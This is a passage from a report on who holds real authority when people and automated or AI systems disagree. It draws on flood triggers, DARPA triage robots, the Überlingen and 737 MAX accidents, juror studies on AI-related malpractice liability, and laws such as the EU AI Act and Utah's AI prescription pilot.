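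A trigger can also be reached too late. In April 2026, WFP and a partner organisation were monitoring rainfall and river levels in north-eastern Bangladesh, where early flash floods can destroy the rice crop. On 28 April, a government bulletin reported that the river at Moulavibazar was already above its danger level, which meant fields were under water. According to WFP, a working group of the agencies involved confirmed the same day that the activation trigger had been reached. By then, it was too late for aid to help farmers who had already lost their crop prepare for the flood.

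Triggers reduce discretion on the day, but in this case they did not remove it. The working group was applying the final draft of a national plan, so people still had to judge whether the draft was good enough to act on and confirm that the measurement met its definition.

The year before, a different kind of trigger had worked in time in Teknaf, in the far south, where the plan depended on a forecast of heavy rain from the national weather service. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of floods in Bangladesh* describes how agencies acted ahead of the predicted floods after the service issued such a forecast on 28 May 2025. A rainfall forecast gives more warning than a river gauge but is wrong more often. Whoever writes the plan therefore chooses between risking more false alarms and risking late help, and the people affected may not find out about that choice until a flood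 comes.

These choices are becoming more common. Bangladesh had 24 such mechanisms in 2026, covering eight kinds of hazard and backed by more than $36 million (United Nations in Bangladesh, *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh*, 2026). The people who write the thresholds could correct most of the problems above by reviewing each plan after every season, including seasons when it wasn't triggered. Otherwise they could easily overlook a miss, because a trigger that doesn't go off produces no activation report.

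### Hurricane forecasters keep the final say

Since 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have consulted an AI model from Google DeepMind alongside their older models. AI forecasts do not automatically trigger any action. The centre still issues the official forecast and the warnings, and state and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation.

The forecasters therefore have both the formal authority and a realistic chance to use it. They work with several models, so they can see when one model's prediction differs from the rest, which a nurse with a single sepsis score cannot do. They also publish a written discussion of how they interpreted the evidence for each forecast. Few hospitals keep a comparable record for alerts. Researchers could compare the AI's predictions with the official forecasts to find out whether forecasters have begun to follow it almost every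 time.

This would not necessarily be a bad sign, because, as with diagnosis, people have to be more selective about overriding a model as it becomes more accurate. But a forecaster who rarely departs from the model may find it harder to do so when a storm behaves strangely, and evacuation orders take so long to carry out that a late correction is not much use.

### Robots that rank the wounded

Much of the newest evidence on AI in emergencies comes from prize competitions. In September, XPRIZE (2026) announced the awards in its $11 million wildfire competition, which had one track for detecting fires from space and another for responding to them autonomously. Such results show what the technology can do under test conditions, but not who would decide to evacuate a town when a satellite detects smoke.

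DARPA's Triage Challenge is more informative because medics took part. Unlike the agency's In the Moment programme, it tests whether machines can find wounded people and assess how badly hurt they are. DARPA held the final in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. In one scenario, a tornado had hit an open-air market and left 54 simulated casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others wandered around asking for help (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

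RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize with drones and three four-legged robots. The drones mapped open areas while the robots went into buildings. A camera on each robot's arm estimated heart rate from tiny changes in skin colour, and a 3D camera measured breathing from chest movement. A program called Morty then estimated how urgently each person needed evacuation. Fabbretti (2026) reports in *Perros robot y drones capaces de detectar heridos* that rescuers with this help found all the simulated casualties, while medics without it found about half.

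This large difference is in finding people, and some of it probably came from having more searchers. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) allowed each team up to ten machines in the exercises with medics, and the machines set off first. Pamplin's *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a presentation by the programme's manager, gives their lead as five minutes. The result doesn't show how much the machines' ranking of casualties added, or whether more casualties would have lived.

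The machines did not take authority from medics over wounded people whom no medic would have reached in time, because no medic would have made a decision about them. This reasoning does not apply to casualties whom a medic would have found anyway.

### What the medics and operators could change

DARPA's competition rules required the software to locate people, assess their injuries and assign triage categories without human help. Team members could steer a robot or stop it in an emergency, but they were not allowed to confirm or reject a category, even if they could see on the video that it was wrong. This restriction makes sense for a competition, since DARPA wanted to test the software and not its operators' medical judgement, but it would be hard to defend in a real disaster.

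Medics had more freedom. Each team gave them a phone or tablet app that had to show at least each casualty's location, whether the case was urgent, and whether the casualty was bleeding severely or having trouble breathing. The medics reviewed this information before they started, then decided whom to treat. Teams could also let their systems take in updates from medics. The right to override the system therefore went to the person next to the casualty, who could see and touch things that a robot at least two metres away could not.

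Fabbretti also reports that the robots needed human supervision for about 40% of their runs. Since the rules prohibited people from helping with triage, this supervision must have concerned steering and safety, not the medical assessments.

The scoring gave teams a reason to limit human control of the machines. In the exercises with medics, half the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and sorted casualties. Another 20% depended on the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time, and the rest depended on evacuation decisions. A team also received a 15-point bonus if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the time. If the main score runs from 0 to 100, that bonus is worth as much as treating three-quarters of the severely injured in time. An operator who found more people by taking the controls might have lost the team the prize. None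 of the five measures counted how often medics noticed that a casualty's category was wrong.

The categories' error rate matters because DARPA wants to change which casualties a person examines. Pamplin's presentation contrasts current practice, in which medics examine every casualty by hand, with a future in which they start with those the machines mark as priorities. Someone the software wrongly classifies as stable would then wait, even though no person had judged them stable. When casualties far outnumber medics, many people wait unexamined anyway, so the software could still be an improvement, but only if it is good at detecting patients who look well but are not.

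The available figures suggest this is difficult. To win a prize for assessing injuries in the final, a team had to get at least 60% of its evacuation priorities right. A parallel competition tested software that predicts which trauma patients will need life-saving treatment. Pamplin reports the 2025 results as *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates. The first is the share of patients needing treatment whom the software identifies, and the second is the share of other patients whom it correctly clears. Guessing scores 50%. Using vital signs alone, five of the nine teams scored above 70% at predicting who would need blood, and none scored above 80%.

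Suppose that 10 of the 54 people in the market needed blood and that the software scored 75% on both halves of the measure. It would miss two or three of the ten and wrongly flag 11 of the other 44. A medic using its list would still do much better than one choosing at random, but would have good reason to check the people it ranked low. The data came from real patients on their way to hospital or already there, not from robots at the scene. The teams also had another year to improve before the final.

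Performance also varied a lot with conditions. In 2025 the leading team, DART, scored 536 points in one of the two disaster scenarios and 192 in the other, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*. One reason, according to Gaus, an engineer quoted by the University of Maryland, is that robots miss casualties whom people easily recognise, such as someone who is half buried or has lost a limb, if their training data contained nothing similar. He recommends giving robots the tasks that suit them, such as surveying the scene from the air, and leaving others to people.

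A medic can follow this advice only if the system shows its blind spots. A map with 40 marked casualties looks complete, and a medic with little time may not search areas where it shows nobody. This would be automation bias, but it wouldn't appear in override figures because the medic has no recommendation to reject.

DARPA may already have data that would show how much the medics relied on the machines. It tracked the medics by GPS and knew where each casualty was, how badly hurt they were meant to be and how the software had classified them. Researchers could combine these data to count how often a medic walked past someone marked urgent to reach someone who was not, and how often the medic was right to do so.

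## Accident investigations: what happens when crew and machine disagree

Flight recorders on airliners store what the instruments showed, what the crew said and how they moved the controls, and public investigators often publish a second-by-second account after a crash. Hospital wards and disaster sites mostly lack this kind of record. Aviation also has the longest history of handing safety decisions to machines, although most of those machines followed fixed rules and were not AI.

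An accident report explains one failure in detail, but it can't show how often crews were right to override a machine, or how often a machine saved them, because investigators rarely write reports on flights that land safely.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the same controller in Zurich. Each carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. At that height, if TCAS calculates that another aircraft will come dangerously close within 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, usually a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

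The times in the table come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing; the Tupolev's pilot is already pushing the nose down |
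| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says climb; the pilot in command replies that the controller "is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, then places the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster, and they do |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster; the copilot points this out, but they keep descending |

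The Zurich controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the on-screen conflict warning. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone. The Zurich controller would have had to act at least a minute earlier than he did to keep the aircraft properly apart.

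The copilot who objected sat behind the pilots and had no assigned role on the flight. Like Adam Hart in Henderson, he noticed the problem but lacked the authority to change the decision. The pilot in command was qualified to teach crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other, but the copilot had never taken a course in it.

The BFU could not establish why the pilot in command followed the controller's instruction. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or may not have realised that the other crew would probably be getting the opposite instruction. The rules gave him little help. His aircraft's manual described looking out and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS. International rules also advised against this, but left the pilot in command full authority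 to decide how to resolve a conflict.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had followed TCAS.

### Giving the machine priority

Any clear order of priority might have saved the two aircraft, but there are good reasons to put TCAS first. It coordinates both aircraft, while the Zurich controller could not see its advisories. Another reason, from safety advice reported by the aviation news service FlightGlobal, is that TCAS data are more accurate than the controller's radar data and update faster.

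The BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots be required to obey a resolution advisory regardless of what the controller says. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre.

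Controllers therefore lost accountability along with authority, whereas bank staff in Lee and colleagues' interviews still had to answer for loans that software had refused. TCAS can't be held accountable, and its designers gained much of the real authority that controllers lost. They chose how many seconds before a possible collision it intervenes and how fast the aircraft should climb, and neither the pilot nor the controller can adjust those values during a flight.

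Authority transfers only in these emergencies. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, a safety notice, reminds pilots that they must follow the controller until a resolution advisory sounds. Some had ignored the controller's instructions after only seeing another aircraft on the TCAS display.

Manufacturers have since delegated more of the manoeuvre to automation. Airbus' *Preventing mid air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes an autopilot that can fly the avoidance manoeuvre. FlightGlobal reports that it does so unless the pilot overrides it, which changes the pilot's role from carrying out an instruction to vetoing an action. SESAR JU's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) found in a 2011 trial that an automatic response began within four seconds.

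### What pilots do with the rule

Pilots don't always follow the rule. Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a later incident in which a Boeing 767 pilot followed a controller's instruction to climb although TCAS had issued a "descend" command. The other aircraft was also climbing, as its own TCAS instructed, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used European radar data on 1,176 resolution advisories to measure how often pilots follow them. By the first method, 38% of aircraft had reached the required rate of climb or descent after eight seconds and 55% after twelve. A second method, which allows for reaction time and how quickly an aircraft can change course, gave 55% and 54%. For plain instructions to climb or descend, like those at Überlingen, at most 33% of responses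 were correct by either method.

These figures probably overstate how defiant pilots were. By the second method, another 31% were moving the right way after eight seconds, but too weakly or too slowly. The pilots' and controllers' federations warned in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34% of advisories led to a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. That figure comes from the first method, which Michalski and Drozdowski think may overcount such cases. By the second method, the figure was about 5% for climb and descend instructions.

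Some pilots disregard TCAS on purpose. *TCAS RA Survey* found that the most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, cited in 45% of such events, was that they had seen the other aircraft. But a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, especially at night. *ACAS II*, a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), warns that crews could read some aircraft manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory because of what they see.

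Lack of practice may matter more than distrust. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021) reports one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years, whereas some hospital alerts appear many times a day. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, which TCAS may issue even when controllers have separated the aircraft correctly. Pilots may have learned that many advisories don't mean a collision is imminent.

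### Software the pilots had not heard of

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews fought a machine that was acting on false data and could not stop it in time. This is the opposite of the danger at Überlingen, where a crew overrode a machine that was working properly.

Boeing had added software called MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

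On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. In response, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, MCAS, repeatedly pushed the nose down after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

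The pilots could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The pilots had to recognise the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they would normally expect to be continuous, whereas MCAS kept stopping and starting. A stall warning was also shaking the captain's control column, and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had not simulated all these warnings together when it tested how pilots would respond to MCAS.

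The night before, a different crew had used the switches to survive the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit reportedly helped them work out what to do. The crew's maintenance report did not mention the switches, so the next crew didn't learn how the previous one had regained control.

After the crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines to use the switches. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so on 10 March 2019, when a sensor failed shortly after take-off. This cut power to the motor that moves the tail, so they had to move it by turning a wheel by hand, but at their speed the force of the air made this extremely hard. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

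The captains had full formal authority on both flights, and nothing in MCAS prevented them from switching it off. The Lion Air crew didn't know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew knew much more, but they had very little time and the prescribed remedy barely worked at that speed. A right to override gives someone real authority only if they can recognise the fault, know how to stop the machine, and have enough time and physical control to recover afterwards.

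Regulators gave the machine more authority after the Überlingen collision and less after the MAX crashes. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the control column. Pilots also have to practise with it in a simulator.

### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and their news coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the definition quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

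Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column, names three of these cases: the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The table adds Überlingen and Lion Air and compares the official findings in all five.

| Accident | What the operators did | Faults in design or organisation |
|---|---|---|
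| Three Mile Island | Cut back emergency cooling water | Poor training, confusing procedures and an indicator that did not show a valve was stuck open |
| Überlingen | The controller acted late; the Tupolev crew descended against TCAS | Contradictory rules and only one controller at work |
| Air France 447 | Stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall | Speed sensors that iced up, little practice in manual flying at altitude and a confusing stall warning |
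| Uber test car | The safety driver was looking at a phone | Weak safety management and little supervision of drivers |
| Lion Air 610 | Coordinated poorly and did not carry out the right checklist | Dependence on one sensor, no description of MCAS in the manual and wrong assumptions about pilots' reactions |

Investigators did not blame only the operators in any of these cases. After Überlingen, their broadest criticism was of the air traffic company Skyguide, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and the company accepted that its controller training and safety management had been deficient. Investigators have a different task from courts. The BFU wrote that the sole purpose of its work was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

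Investigators don't always agree on how much weight the crew's actions deserve. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 concentrated on MCAS. The US and French agencies accepted that MCAS was central, but objected that the report did not adequately cover how the pilots had handled the aircraft.

Elish's idea better fits some of the consequences outside the investigations. Arizona prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. After Überlingen, however, a Swiss court convicted several Skyguide employees, including managers. A man who lost his wife and children in the collision had killed the controller in 2004, before the convictions.

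Some of these operators had more control than "barely controlled" suggests. The Uber driver could have braked, and the Air France pilots had full control once the autopilot disconnected. But the pilots were badly prepared to use that control because they lacked clear information and recent practice, much like a specialist who has relied on RadPlan for a year and suddenly has to plan without it.

### One pilot or two

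European regulators have been considering whether automation could replace one of the two pilots for part of a flight. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other rested. Single-pilot operation would have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA requires any such change to be at least as safe as current practice.

A study for the agency by the Dutch aerospace institute NLR found in June 2025 that no one could currently show this, even for the more limited change (African Pilot, *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists among the unsolved risks that a lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated, and would have no colleague to check for mistakes. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight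 Operations* (2025) describes a pause until there is more research and better technology, so "rules out" in AFM.aero's headline is too strong. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats before it reconsiders.

Pilots' unions welcomed the pause. AVweb attributes their concern to safety and job security. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reports that the decision followed strong opposition from the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union. The unions have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, but the regulator's study supports their safety argument.

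Airliners in Europe still needed two pilots in late 2026. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reported that the agency had postponed its decision on reduced crews by three years. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to remain at the research stage for some years. In May 2026, EASA also revised its non-binding advice on how many people should be in the cockpit (*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, 2026).

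The Überlingen collision provides some evidence for both sides of this dispute. The Boeing's copilot had just left for the lavatory, so the captain responded to TCAS alone. He was descending at the required rate within 12 seconds, which suggests that one pilot can manage the manoeuvre. But the crew took 23 seconds to tell the controller, partly because the captain had no help and partly because the radio frequency was busy. The Tupolev had five people in its cockpit, and one of them was right about TCAS, but the two aircraft still collided.

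### What hospitals could borrow

Aviation's clearest lesson for hospitals is to decide in advance who yields when a person and a machine disagree. Aviation gives TCAS priority because it can coordinate two aircraft in seconds, which neither a pilot nor a controller can do. Hospitals need not give the machine priority, since in Henderson the nurse had information that the alert lacked. A hospital could therefore let whoever finds a specific danger at the bedside pause the treatment until a prescriber has looked at the patient.

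Staff also need to practise handling disagreements with the machine. The Boeing crew at Überlingen had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, but the Tupolev crew had not. Hospitals could stage a dispute like the one in Henderson. The exercise would have to train the supervisor as well as the nurse, since the Tupolev's copilot did speak up, to no effect.

A rule as strict as the one for TCAS would be dangerous for most hospital alerts. TCAS has one narrow task, and following an unnecessary advisory usually causes little more than a brief change of altitude. At Duke, only about one in five red cards was right, so a rule to treat every flagged patient for sepsis would have meant treating about four people unnecessarily for each one who needed it. Fluids and antibiotics can harm people who don't need them.

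Regulators certify TCAS to common standards and require it on large airliners, whereas hospitals use many different warning systems and often set their own thresholds. Pilots also usually get one clear instruction. When two cockpit alarms might conflict, manuals can rank them, as the Tupolev's did by giving ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS. A nurse may have to deal with several systems in one shift with no such ranking.

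Public investigation would be easier to adopt. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, issued its first recommendation three months after the Überlingen mid-air collision, long before its final report. The hospital in Henderson, by contrast, would not discuss its case.

Investigators need to examine near misses too. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes how two airliners carrying 677 people almost collided over Japan in January 2001, in circumstances nearly identical to the Tupolev's. International rules on TCAS were still contradictory 17 months later, when its crew had to choose. The equivalent for a hospital would be to investigate refusals like Hart's even when the patient is unharmed.

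## Law and blame: who answers for the outcome

Accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others. When AI contributes to a patient's harm, the patient's family is the first to decide who must answer for it, followed by jurors, judges and licensing boards. Too few of these cases have reached court to show how they usually end, so researchers have presented volunteers with hypothetical ones.

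### Blaming the hospital

In two studies published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues compared how people reacted when something went wrong in a hospital, depending on whether the case involved AI or only a human physician. According to the University of Cambridge, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, file a complaint and consider legal action when AI was involved. They reacted less strongly if the physician seemed to be working actively with the AI rather than simply relying on it.

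Hospitals therefore can't expect to shift the blame to software. However, the studies measured what people thought they would do, and many people who say they would sue never do. Hospitals could also use the finding to reduce complaints, either by giving doctors time to examine the AI's recommendations or by making doctors' involvement more visible to patients. The second is cheaper, and patients may not be able to tell it from the first.

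In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a UK survey, 110 of 146 respondents (75%) agreed that a hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results from AI working without human supervision. This does not show whom they would blame if a doctor had signed off on the result.

### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

An individual doctor runs the greatest legal risk by disagreeing with an AI that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in invented lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly varied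 what they told jurors about the AI. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and a stated share of its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, but the radiologist disagreed | Nearly 75% |

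The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. Radiologists who went along with an AI that also missed it lost half the time, while those who overrode an AI that caught it lost nearly three-quarters of the time.

Bernstein thinks jurors tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and says that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. But the same information also helped radiologists who had agreed with the AI when it was wrong, so it doesn't clearly make disagreeing safer relative to agreeing.

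The team then tested whether the order of work matters. In this second experiment, published in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about the same missed bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 74.7% of jurors sided against the radiologist who looked once and 52.9% against the one who looked twice. It interprets the result as a penalty for seeming to "rubber-stamp" the AI, but the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions.

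The second look protected the radiologist, but the patient suffered the same brain damage either way. In practice, a first reading without AI might help doctors catch more bleeds, but it takes longer, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. The Swedish screening trial required a first reading without AI only for high-risk scans.

### When the AI recommends the usual treatment

Jurors also care whether the AI's advice matches normal practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a scenario in which an AI advised a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the woman was harmed because the physician followed bad advice or rejected good advice. Participants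 rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. They included German physicians because courts there rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings.

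| Participants | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts unusual dose | Rejects unusual dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

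Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected an AI's advice to provide standard care. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, whether the physician accepted or rejected it made little difference to the rating. In Henderson, Adam Hart likewise refused to follow an alert that pointed to the standard sepsis treatment. However, he had a specific reason for refusing, and none of these experiments involved a nurse.

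Tobia and colleagues predicted that jurors would favour following AI more strongly as its use became common. Sara Gerke, a law professor, made a similar prediction in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). So far, however, the penalty for rejecting standard advice has fallen among US adults, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The two studies recruited people differently, so attitudes may have changed less than these figures suggest, but there is no sign that the penalty grew. Nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint of 4, so participants generally found even the harmful decisions fairly reasonable.

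### Whether blame moves authority to the machine

If jurors punish overriding a correct AI more than following a wrong one, a cautious clinician has a reason to comply. Let p be the probability, in the clinician's judgement, that the AI is wrong. Let F be the chance of losing a lawsuit after following a wrong AI, and V the chance of losing one after overriding a correct AI. Overriding is legally safer only if

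p × F > (1 − p) × V, or p > V / (V + F)

In the brain bleed case, F is about 50% and V about 75%, so a radiologist who thought only about the verdict would follow the AI unless it was more than 60% likely to be wrong. If jurors treated both mistakes equally, that threshold would be 50%. Real authority therefore shifts towards the machine, but not very far.

This calculation assumes that both mistakes are equally likely to end in court, but often they aren't. If an AI wrongly flags a bleed and the radiologist agrees, the usual result is another scan and some worry, and few patients would sue over that. F is then close to zero and the threshold close to 100%. Baird said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that this leads to unnecessary tests for patients.

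Doctors face much less legal pressure to follow the AI when it finds nothing wrong. A radiologist who still suspects a bleed can order another scan at little legal risk. Fear of blame should therefore make doctors follow the AI more often when it flags a problem than when it doesn't, which would raise the number of tests.

There is much less evidence that clinicians behave this way. The experiments measured the reactions of jurors and medical experts, not the decisions of doctors who feared a lawsuit. Radiologists in the Swedish trial often rejected the AI's strongest warnings. But Sweden compensates injured patients through an insurance scheme that doesn't require proof of negligence, so disagreeing with the AI may have felt safer there than in the United States. Tacconelli and colleagues think that fear of liability affects doctors mostly through hospital policies and insurers.

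An AI can't pay damages, so any blame that people place on it has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors cases of harm from generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a weight-loss plan. At first, 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the law does not allow this and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed the AI, its user and the victim.

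Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. In some US states, a victim who is even slightly at fault cannot recover any damages. In a hospital, the user would often be the clinician, who could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But none of the cases took place in a hospital, and the range is too wide to say how often this would happen to clinicians.

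### Laws that say who decides

A law can counter these pressures by specifying who must make a decision and what power that person must have. The EU's AI Act does this in the most detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients, and much of the AI in medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An ambulance service that disciplined every dispatcher who ignored an alert would probably not meet this standard.

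Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before subjecting the workers to a high-risk system. This would probably cover tools like those Kaiser's advice nurses describe, since the Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as high-risk. But the requirement gives workers no power to refuse a system. A nurse who has to answer a sepsis alert may also count only as the system's user, not as someone subject to it.

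EU lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and worker monitoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals can buy and install such systems without having to show that anyone has the authority to overrule them.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The lender still had the formal right to decide, so the court was in effect looking at real authority. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital score that staff almost always follow, although the ruling concerned lending.

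Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has prohibited health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that judgement, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the clinician who requested the treatment. The law gives the insurer's reviewer formal authority over the software but sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

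Other state laws restrict how software is presented. California prohibits AI companies from using terms that imply their product holds a healthcare licence, and Oregon doesn't allow software to use the title "nurse". These laws help patients know whether they are dealing with a person and protect the value of a nurse's licence, but they don't prevent a hospital from giving a nurse's tasks to software with a different name. Illinois went further in 2025 by banning AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care.

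Few of these laws determine who pays for harm. Nguyen and colleagues point to one that does, a 2026 Colorado law under which courts divide fault between an AI's developer and the organisation that uses it. It covers only discrimination claims, not claims over a missed diagnosis.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing the opposite approach, which may eventually let software make a medical decision alone. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

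The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which state officials and the company, Doctronic, signed in October 2025. A renewal works in four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
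4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a physician.

The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs that the software can renew. Some are life-critical, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which reduce the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause serious bleeding. A wrong renewal or a gap in treatment could harm these patients.

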